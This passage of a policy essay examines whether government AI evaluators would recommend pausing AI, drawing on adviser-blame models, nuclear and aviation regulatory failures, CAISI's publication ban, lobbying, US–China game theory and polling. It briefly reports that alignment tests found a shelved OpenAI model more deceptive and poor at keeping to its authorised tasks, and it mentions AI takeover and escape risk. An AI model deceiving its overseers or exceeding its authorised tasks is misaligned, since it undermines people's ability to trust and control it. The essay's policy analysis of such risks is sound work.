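The evidence so far mostly favours the sceptic, but the earlier model covered an official who called for a pause and got one. If leaders instead reject an adviser's recommendation to pause, nobody can blame the adviser for an expensive pause, and the adviser can use the memo to show that they recommended one if disaster follows.

Let q be the probability that leaders act on the recommendation, and S the punishment for having made it, whether or not it was right. The other letters mean what they did before. Speaking now costs the adviser S + qF(1 − pr) on average, and silence still costs paM. An adviser who cares only about blame therefore recommends a pause when:

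p > (S + qF) / (aM + qrF)

The figures in the first row of the earlier table (F = 10, M = 20, a = 0.3, r = 0.2) give the following results.

| Chance that leaders act (q) | Punishment for speaking (S) | Adviser's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 125%, so the adviser never speaks |
| 0.1 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 113%, so the adviser never speaks |

If advisers lose nothing by speaking, those whom leaders usually ignore will warn fairly readily, and those whom leaders always ignore will warn about almost anything. This contradicts part of the sceptic's case, namely that people keep quiet when they expect leaders to reject their advice. Likely rejection does make speaking less worthwhile for advisers who want to prevent a disaster, but it makes speaking safer for those who want to protect themselves.

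But the incentive disappears quickly once leaders punish people for speaking. In the last row, the punishment is smaller than the blame for a needless pause, yet the adviser never speaks up. Whether government advisers warn too much or too little therefore depends heavily on S. This is why the treatment of Messonnier and Monarez matters even to people who are sure of their evidence.

Advisers can also protect themselves by being vague. An adviser who writes that the institute "cannot rule out" serious misuse would look good at an inquiry and probably annoy nobody. Advisers are therefore likely to give a lot of vague warnings and very few recommendations to pause. Ministers who receive vague warnings every month may well stop reading them.

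A stronger reason to expect candour is that many of these people care about the danger. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer names as CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Someone with that view has a good deal to lose by staying quiet. In the Partnership's survey, 95.4% of respondents said it was important that their work contributed to the public good, though this is easy to say in a survey.

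Officials' resignations are better evidence. At least four senior CDC officials resigned the week Monarez lost her job. One of them, Debra Houry, wrote to colleagues that science at the agency should never be "censored or subject to political pauses". Resigning over a principle gets attention, but it also removes the people most willing to speak up, so the next warning depends on those who stayed.

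### OpenAI's shelved model and dismissed researchers

Company leaders sometimes act on bad news from their own testers. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

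OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals were releasing models, which is real evidence that a company can listen to its testers. It helped that OpenAI had standards, because its testers could report that the model had failed them. That is easier than arguing that a model is too dangerous when nobody has set a limit. The decision also concerned only one model, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody at the company had to tell its leaders to stop for longer or to ask the rest of the industry to stop.

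Less than two weeks after news of the shelved model, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job.

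Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control who sees its secrets, and researchers can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't tell how accurate each account is without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had.

Their former colleagues may not know either. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff can't tell what is permitted, their safest course is to say less to every outside evaluator, including the government's. CAISSI and the British institute rely on developers' staff to explain how a model works and where to look for problems, so they could miss a danger because someone at the company was afraid to mention it.

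## How political leaders override technical advice, and when they are entitled to

Political leaders can stop a recommendation to pause from having any effect, even after an evaluator has made it and the institute's director has sent it on. Any act by leaders that does this is a *political override*. Overrides differ mainly in how easily outsiders can see them.

Public rejection is the easiest form of override to see. A minister tells Parliament that the institute has recommended a pause and that the government won't order one. Dismissing the adviser also makes news, but the leader can give another reason for it. Delay is less obvious, because a minister who asks for another round of tests hasn't refused anything, and the developer can release the model while the tests go on. Leaders can also move the question to another body, such as a new committee or a security agency, and call it a reorganisation.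 Stopping publication is the hardest to notice, because people outside the government don't know what they would otherwise have read.

The less visible forms of override are safer for leaders, who don't have to give reasons and may never have to admit that they received any advice. Suppose a leader who openly rejects a correct warning takes blame of 20 after the disaster, the figure used earlier for a missed danger. A leader who buries the warning takes blame of 40 if investigators find the memo, because people hate a cover-up, and none if they don't. If they find it 30% of the time, the expected blame is 12, so burying the warning is safer. With these levels of blame, a leader gains from openness only if the chance of discovery is above one-half. President Ford's advisers thought discovery was likely in 1976, because they expected someone to leak the swine flu memo if Ford rejected it.

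Two American safety regulators, one for nuclear power and one for aviation, have left unusually good records of how a strong case for stopping can fail. Agency managers, not elected leaders, made the decisions in both cases, so these were not political overrides in the strict sense. But any minister could use the same methods.

### The Davis-Besse shutdown order

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station in Ohio. The steel vessel around its reactor has a removable lid, and 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid to guide the control rods. In early 2001, the operator of a similar plant found cracks running around some of that plant's nozzles. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and the reactor would lose the water that cools its fuel.

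That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect the plants' nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The reactor had to be shut down for the inspection, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 most vulnerable plants for which the NRC hadn't agreed a date.

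*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the agency's Inspector General, reconstructs what happened next. Six other reactors of the same make had already been inspected, and all six had cracks. On 16 November, the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down. In his covering note, he called it "unacceptable" to run the plant past December without an inspection. The agency's engineers and lawyers had reviewed the order, and on 21 November it went to the five commissioners who run the NRC.

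Six days later a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked whether the company could offer anything to make it unnecessary. By that afternoon the company had offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, to run it slightly cooler until then, and to take extra precautions against an accident.

On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer, and the manager in charge held two votes. In the first, three people voted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The manager then asked whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it wasn't. The next day the head of the reactor office accepted the company's date, and the NRC never issued the order.

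When FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles in February, it found cracks in five of them, none close to causing a disaster. During the repairs it unexpectedly found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about five inches long and six inches deep into the lid. Only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water there. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called this the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

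The Inspector General concluded that a desire to save FirstEnergy money had driven the delay "in large part". Staff had also come to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. A senior official admitted that the agency worried about having to defend its orders in court. The agency didn't need an order in this case, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the head of the reactor office that the company would shut the plant by the end of December if NRC staff remained unconvinced that it was safe.

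The deadline itself weakened the staff's case. They had chosen 31 December because it was the end of the year and gave owners time to book scarce inspection equipment. The commissioners' aides asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not on 5 January, and the staff had no good answer. They ended up defending the date, when their real point was that nobody knew the lid's condition. An AI institute could easily have the same problem. If it recommended a pause once a model succeeded in nine runs out of ten, someone would ask why eight was acceptable.

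In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied for all five commissioners. He rejected four of the five findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted part of the fifth. He argued that the NRC had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range its staff had predicted. He also argued that it was unfair to judge the decision by the hole, because nobody had known about it. He accepted that staff should have written down their reasons at the time. They finished doing so only in December 2002, a year after the decision.

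The commissioners were right to warn against hindsight. The staff who wanted the order were worried about cracked nozzles, and the managers predicted correctly on that question. But one reason to stop a plant and look inside is that inspectors may find a problem nobody predicted. A halt to examine an AI model could also reveal such a problem.

One of the three dissenters, the risk analyst Steven Long, thought the official account made the staff sound more united than they were. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he told the commissioners that managers had outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting, and that in the first vote the managers had opposed the order and the reviewers had supported it. He had agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to fail within a few weeks, but not that there was "no significant safety concern".

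Long also found two faults in the risk calculation that the managers relied on. They had argued that running the plant for another 47 days added an acceptably small risk under the NRC's guidelines. Long pointed out that, by the same method, the 150 days the NRC had already allowed would have broken those guidelines. The calculation also left out four nozzles near the centre of the lid, because FirstEnergy had discounted the possibility that cracks there could eject a nozzle. Those four included the only nozzle with a crack running around it and both nozzles where acid had eaten into the lid. Long said he was criticising how the managers had decided, not claiming that they had reached the wrong answer.

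Nobody seems to have threatened the three dissenters. They told the head of the reactor office that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. The managers got a unanimous vote by asking an easier question. If evaluators at an AI institute had been asking whether a developer should stop, their director could do the same by asking them instead whether an attack was likely before the developer's next update.

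### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued a safety directive on 7 November. On 3 December its staff completed a standard risk analysis, in which they predicted that a fleet of 4,800 of the aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if Boeing didn't fix the fault, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

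The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Three days later, after many other countries had grounded the aircraft, President Trump announced that the United States would too.

The public learned about the analysis only in December 2019, when a House committee released it. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

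The figure of 15 crashes makes the decision look worse than it was, because nobody planned to fly the aircraft for 45 years without a fix. Fewer than 400 were in service at the time. If the predicted accidents were spread evenly over aircraft and years, the chance of another crash within six months was between 1% and 2%, and the expected number of deaths was about two.

That was still a large risk by the standards of modern aviation. In its May 2019 testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA boasted that only one passenger had died on a commercial flight in the United States in ten years. It also said that "data-driven decision making" had guided its response to both crashes, although it had not yet made the most important piece of data public.

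The FAA had some reasons for its choice. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, the agency said such analyses often overstate the danger, and it had secured Boeing's agreement to tell flight crews how to respond to the fault. A second crash after only three months suggests that this analysis understated the danger, though a single crash could have been bad luck.

Nobody outside the FAA could easily check its reasoning. Congress later had an expert panel review the method behind the December 2018 analysis, and the panel recommended a substantial overhaul. The FAA had declined to discuss the analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Government inspectors also told the agency to document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday,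 a homeland security news site.

Unlike CAISI, the NRC and the FAA had the legal power to stop what worried their staff, but their managers still preferred to reach an agreement with the company. Giving an AI agency the power to order a halt would therefore not guarantee that its managers used it.

### The ban on publishing CAISI's findings

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the AI models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, named Sean Cairncross, the president's national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction was supposed to apply while the government implemented the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing the reports.

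The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* had also given much of this work to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency run the classified hacking tests and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. According to Gizmodo, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

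The government had a serious security argument for both changes. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can break into, and which safeguards fail to stop it, would help them. The NSA also knows much more than CAISI about real attackers, and the president might take a warning that a model was too dangerous to release more seriously from the NSA's director than from a small unit in the Commerce Department.

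This argument justifies keeping details secret, but it is a much weaker reason to publish nothing. The government could announce that it had found a serious danger in a model without explaining how to exploit it. It is also harder to see why security required keeping the testing rules secret. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, CBS News found. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

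Rivalry among officials may explain some of this. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a worsening clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. Either man could have wanted control of the testing without having a danger to hide. The reason for the ban would make little difference to an evaluator with a frightening result.

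Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the order's security aims but argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

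Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August. According to a summary by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he asked why officials had blocked the reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Some findings were evidently still getting out, because he cited a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in which CAISI and the British institute found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

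Budd and Khanna both relied heavily on arguments about competition with China. Those arguments were a shrewd way to defend a unit whose reports made Chinese models look unsafe, but they would be much less help to an evaluator whose suppressed memo recommended a pause for American companies.

In autumn 2026 the White House informally asked that the unit's officials report to one of its offices. This could give a recommendation to pause a shorter route to the president, since the memo would no longer have to get past a part-time director and the Commerce Secretary. That is the best argument that closeness would give the unit more influence. But an informal arrangement may leave no record of what the unit advised. An aide could ask for milder wording before anyone had written the memo, and investigators would find nothing to trace.

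The secrecy is unusual for a government safety tester. As ABC News noted, the agency that crash-tests cars shares its results with the public. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. If the council publishes that report, the public may learn something about the dangers even while the unit's findings stay secret.

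### Firing the head of an agency

A leader who can't keep advice secret may still be able to fire the person who gave it. For 90 years American law protected the members of some independent commissions from such firings. The president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the president may remove at will those who exercise executive power on his behalf.

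Dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The NRC is one of them. On the same day, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the Fed's distinct history.

The White House had already shown in April that CAISI's director had no such protection. The ruling matters more to anyone who wants Congress to create a stronger AI agency. The court counted issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power, so Congress probably can't protect the head of an agency that could order a developer to stop from being fired by the president. But the court left open whether Congress could protect officials who exercise no executive power. An institute that only tested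 models and gave advice might qualify, but it couldn't order a developer to stop.

The court also didn't decide whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, or how far the ruling reaches into the ordinary civil service. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad". She was struck that the court had mentioned no exception for civil service protections. Justice Sotomayor predicted in her dissent that the unanswered questions would cause chaos in agencies and lower courts.

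The majority's main argument was about blame. Chief Justice Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's 1788 warning that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". With a single president in charge, voters know whom to punish for a bad decision. They would have no way to punish a decision made by an official the president couldn't remove.

### The case for letting leaders say no

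There is a case for letting elected leaders reject technical advice, including a recommendation to pause AI. Evaluators are well placed to estimate the probability of danger. But how high that probability must be to justify a pause depends on the harm a pause would do, which might include months of delayed medical research and an advantage for China, and on the harm it would prevent, which might include thousands of deaths. Testing models doesn't show evaluators how to weigh these harms, and two people who agree that there is a 10% chance of a disaster can reasonably disagree about a pause. Leaving that choice to a minister makes it accountable, because voters can remove ministers but not evaluators.

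The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that value judgements enter even earlier, when scientists decide what to believe. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be more certain that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

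Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists could avoid these judgements by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 10% must still decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

Heather Douglas later applied the idea to choices scientists make during their research. One of her examples was dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rats' livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone has to classify the borderline slides, and counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous. Wrongly counting them as cancer makes industry pay for needless regulation, while wrongly leaving them out harms the public's health.

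An evaluator testing an AI model has to make the same kind of choice. If the model takes over a copy of a power network only after a small hint, the evaluator must decide whether to count that as a success or a failure. A minister can therefore fairly complain that an evaluator who is very worried about AI has built that worry into the result. But a minister who refuses to act without certainty is also making a value judgement. Demanding absolute proof, as some of the NRC's staff did, means missing many real dangers to avoid a few false alarms.

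Evaluators can't remove these judgements, but they can show where they made them. Suppose they report that the chance of a serious attack is between 10% and 30%, depending on how they treat the runs with hints. A pause is worth it if the attack would do more than ten times as much harm as the pause at the 10% estimate, or more than about 3.3 times as much at the 30% estimate. The minister then has to decide how bad the attack and the pause would be, which is the judgement voters elected the minister to make.

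The democratic argument doesn't defend what happened at Davis-Besse very well. By Long's calculation, the managers' standard for acceptable risk would have allowed two nozzle ejections a year among the country's 69 reactors of that type. The standard was a value judgement about how much danger the public should accept, but no elected leader had made it, and the agency hadn't asked the public for its views or even announced the standard.

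The argument also has a weakness in the case of AI, because an American president answers to American voters but a dangerous model could hurt people anywhere. If the president rejected a pause and attackers then used the model to black out a city in Kenya, the victims could not vote against the president. Winning an election therefore gives a leader less authority to accept this risk than to accept one that falls only on the leader's own voters. This isn't a reason to let evaluators decide instead, since nobody in Kenya elected them either.

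### Telling rejection from suppression

Leaders are entitled to overrule their experts because voters can hold them responsible for the decision. Voters can only do this if they know about the advice, so when leaders reject advice, they must do so openly.

A leader who refuses to pause AI should admit that the institute recommended a pause and explain the refusal. "We accept that the risk is 10% and think a pause would cost too much" is a proper reason, and so is "other experts found a flaw in the test". "We are still considering it" is no longer a proper reason once the developer releases the model. The leader should also give the explanation before anyone knows the outcome. The NRC published its full reasoning on Davis-Besse nine months after workers had found the hole in the reactor lid, when it had a strong motive to make its decision look careful.

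The June instruction to CAISI did badly by this standard. The public learned of it from unnamed sources in a newspaper. When the *Journal* asked for comment, a White House spokeswoman said numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The security argument might well have persuaded people if the government had made it publicly.

Leaders also have to leave the finding as the evaluators wrote it. They may refuse to act on a success rate of nine in ten, but they may not change it to "some success in limited tests". A leader who rejects an accurate finding can still change course later, as can a successor, but anyone who relies on an altered finding will be misled, possibly including the leader. There is no evidence that anyone has altered CAISI's findings, but outsiders cannot check while the full reports stay secret. Where secrecy is necessary, someone outside the administration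 with the right clearance would have to compare the evaluators' version with what leaders told the public.

It is harder to say what counts as a reprisal. Leaders are entitled to senior advisers who share their aims, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can legally remove almost any agency head. Replacing a director who opposes the government's whole approach to AI is ordinary politics, but moving an evaluator to a worse job because of a test result is a reprisal, whatever reason the manager gives. Many cases will fall in between, such as a director who loses the job a week after recommending a pause. If the government has published the recommendation and its reasons for rejecting it, voters can at least judge why the director was removed.

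## Pressure on leaders from industry, rival countries and voters

A sceptic would expect leaders to reject a recommendation to pause AI because AI companies would oppose it and China might not follow. Voters also seemed to be an obstacle because they may not thank anyone for preventing a disaster. But in 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

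### What companies and investors would lose

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a pause would cost five companies $10 billion each and spare 340 million Americans about $300 each in expected harm. The pause would be worth it, since it would prevent about $100 billion of harm at a cost of $50 billion. But the companies will hire lobbyists to oppose it, and very few other people will write to their representatives to support it.

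Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion.

Lobbying has grown quickly too. Washington lobbyists earned a record sum of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. That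 is very little for companies this large. A 0.01% fall in OpenAI's value would cost its owners about $100 million, so the companies could easily spend far more on lobbying if a pause looked likely.

These totals don't show how much anyone spent opposing a slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. Some companies also want more regulation.

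Election money is also divided. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, whose big donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. By June, the "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and the "pro-innovation" groups $22 million (Fortune, 2026). These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation.

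Neither network got much for its money. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, co-author of a New York AI safety law, who lost a primary to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

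These losses matter because much of the groups' influence comes from the threat of spending. Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a huge fund and punishing candidates who wanted regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and that they are now much less frightening. The same is probably true of the AI groups.

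A second-term president can't run again, so super PACs have less influence over the White House than over Congress. The stock market is probably the stronger constraint. In the summer of 2026, roughly 40% of the American market was tied to AI, and about a third of the country's wealth depended on those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a pause cut the price of AI-related shares by a fifth and other shares didn't move, the market would fall by 8%. In principle, a three-month delay shouldn't cost a long-lived company a fifth of its value. But investors might doubt that the pause would end on time, and everyone would know that the president had ordered it.

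Economic growth also depends on AI, although it is hard to say how much. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4% of the American economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates what a pause would cost. Some of that spending had nothing to do with AI, much of the equipment came from abroad, and without the AI boom, cheaper electricity and lower interest rates would have helped other industries grow. A pause on training or releasing models also wouldn't necessarily stop companies from building data centres. Even so, a finance minister who sees that figure will want a say in any decision to pause.

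The companies can also influence leaders by refusing voluntary tests. A leader who orders a pause because of such a test gives every developer a reason to refuse the next one. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that a system built on cooperation "cannot guarantee" results, according to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?*.

The US government considered a stronger system before Trump signed the June 2026 executive order. The Internet Governance Project, a research group sceptical of AI pauses, notes that an earlier proposal resembled the FDA's process for approving medicines, and that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. A leader with a legal right to test models could act on a bad result without worrying about losing access to them.

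### Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and thought winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

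An invented example shows why this argument is powerful. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other loses 4. Each country that continues also causes an expected harm of 1 to both, because an AI disaster would cross borders. The table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China pauses | China continues |
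|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **US continues** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 3 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If China continues, the United States loses 2 by continuing and 5 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both continue and lose 2, even though both would have been better off if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

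The result depends on the numbers. If each country's AI caused an expected harm of 5 instead of 1, continuing would bring the United States a gain of 4 and an expected harm of 5, so it should pause even if China carried on. A leader who believes the danger is this serious can't use China as a reason to refuse a pause.

That reply assumes that American and Chinese AI are separate dangers that add up. They might not be. If a model that escapes human control would do the same damage wherever it was built, and either country will build one if it continues, an American pause alone prevents nothing and still loses the lead. Suppose the expected harm is 5 to each country if either of them continues. The United States then does best by copying China:

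- If China pauses, the United States gets 0 by pausing and loses 1 by continuing.
- If China continues, the United States loses 9 by pausing and 5 by continuing.

The decision now depends on how far the president trusts China to stop. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice only if the chance that China also pauses is above 80%. In general, that chance has to be above the value of the lead divided by the harm. If the harm were 20, the threshold would be 20%. A leader therefore needs less trust in a rival to justify pausing when the danger is greater, though politicians usually talk as if the opposite were true.

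A big lead also weakens the argument. A country a year ahead doesn't lose first place by stopping for three months. In the original table, if a short pause reduced a country's advantage by only 0.5 and avoided a harm of 1, the country would benefit from pausing even if its rival didn't. But American officials and companies worry that the lead isn't that big. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap.

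The Internet Governance Project doubts that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would trust one another enough to stop, or let foreign inspectors look at their software. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, nobody could force it to comply. These problems are a good reason to doubt a permanent worldwide ban, but they are a less convincing argument against a pause of a few months, because a country that starts with little computing power can't catch up in that time.

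American and Chinese leaders have begun to talk about AI, but neither government has announced that they are discussing a pause. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

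A channel for incidents could make a joint pause slightly more likely, because an American president who received a frightening test result could use it to show Beijing. But neither government has described a way to check that the other has stopped training models. Without one, a president can't put the chance of a Chinese pause close to 80%, though 20% might be reasonable if Chinese testers had found the same danger.

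### What voters think of slowing AI

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten of all respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

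Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 67% disapproved. This is limited good news for the Democrats, because 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job.

It is easier to say that AI is moving too fast than to support a pause, because the question about speed didn't mention anything people would have to give up, such as a better chatbot or some of the value of their pension. A Future of Life Institute poll in October 2025 came closer to measuring support for a pause. In it, 64% of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. However, the institute campaigns against building such systems, and "proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to.

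In the 2026 midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, on the same night that the AI-backed candidate lost in South Carolina. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres helped shape several important races, and the Democrats won control of Congress. But people often oppose a data centre because of its electricity use, its water use or the view, and they might have no opinion on whether the models inside it are dangerous. A leader who pauses AI while building more data centres could annoy both the people who oppose data centres and the people who oppose a pause.

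The Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 are a better test of whether voters forgive a costly halt. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support*, by Damien Bol and colleagues, uses an online survey of western Europeans conducted in March and April 2020. It compares people who answered just before their country locked down with people who answered just after. The later group was about four percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. They also trusted the government more and were more satisfied with democracy.

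Four points is enough to decide many elections, and lockdowns burdened ordinary people far more than an AI pause would. Lockdowns kept people from their jobs, schools and relatives, while most of the immediate cost of a pause would fall on companies and shareholders.

Later research attributes less of the rise in trust to lockdowns. Dominik Schraff studied Dutch survey data and concluded that trust in government had risen mainly because infections were rising and people were frightened. Trust also rose in Sweden, which had no lockdown. The goodwill also faded in some countries. Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed eight countries between September 2020 and July 2021 and found that people grew more tired of restrictions over time and as the rules got stricter. This fatigue made them more discontented with politics.

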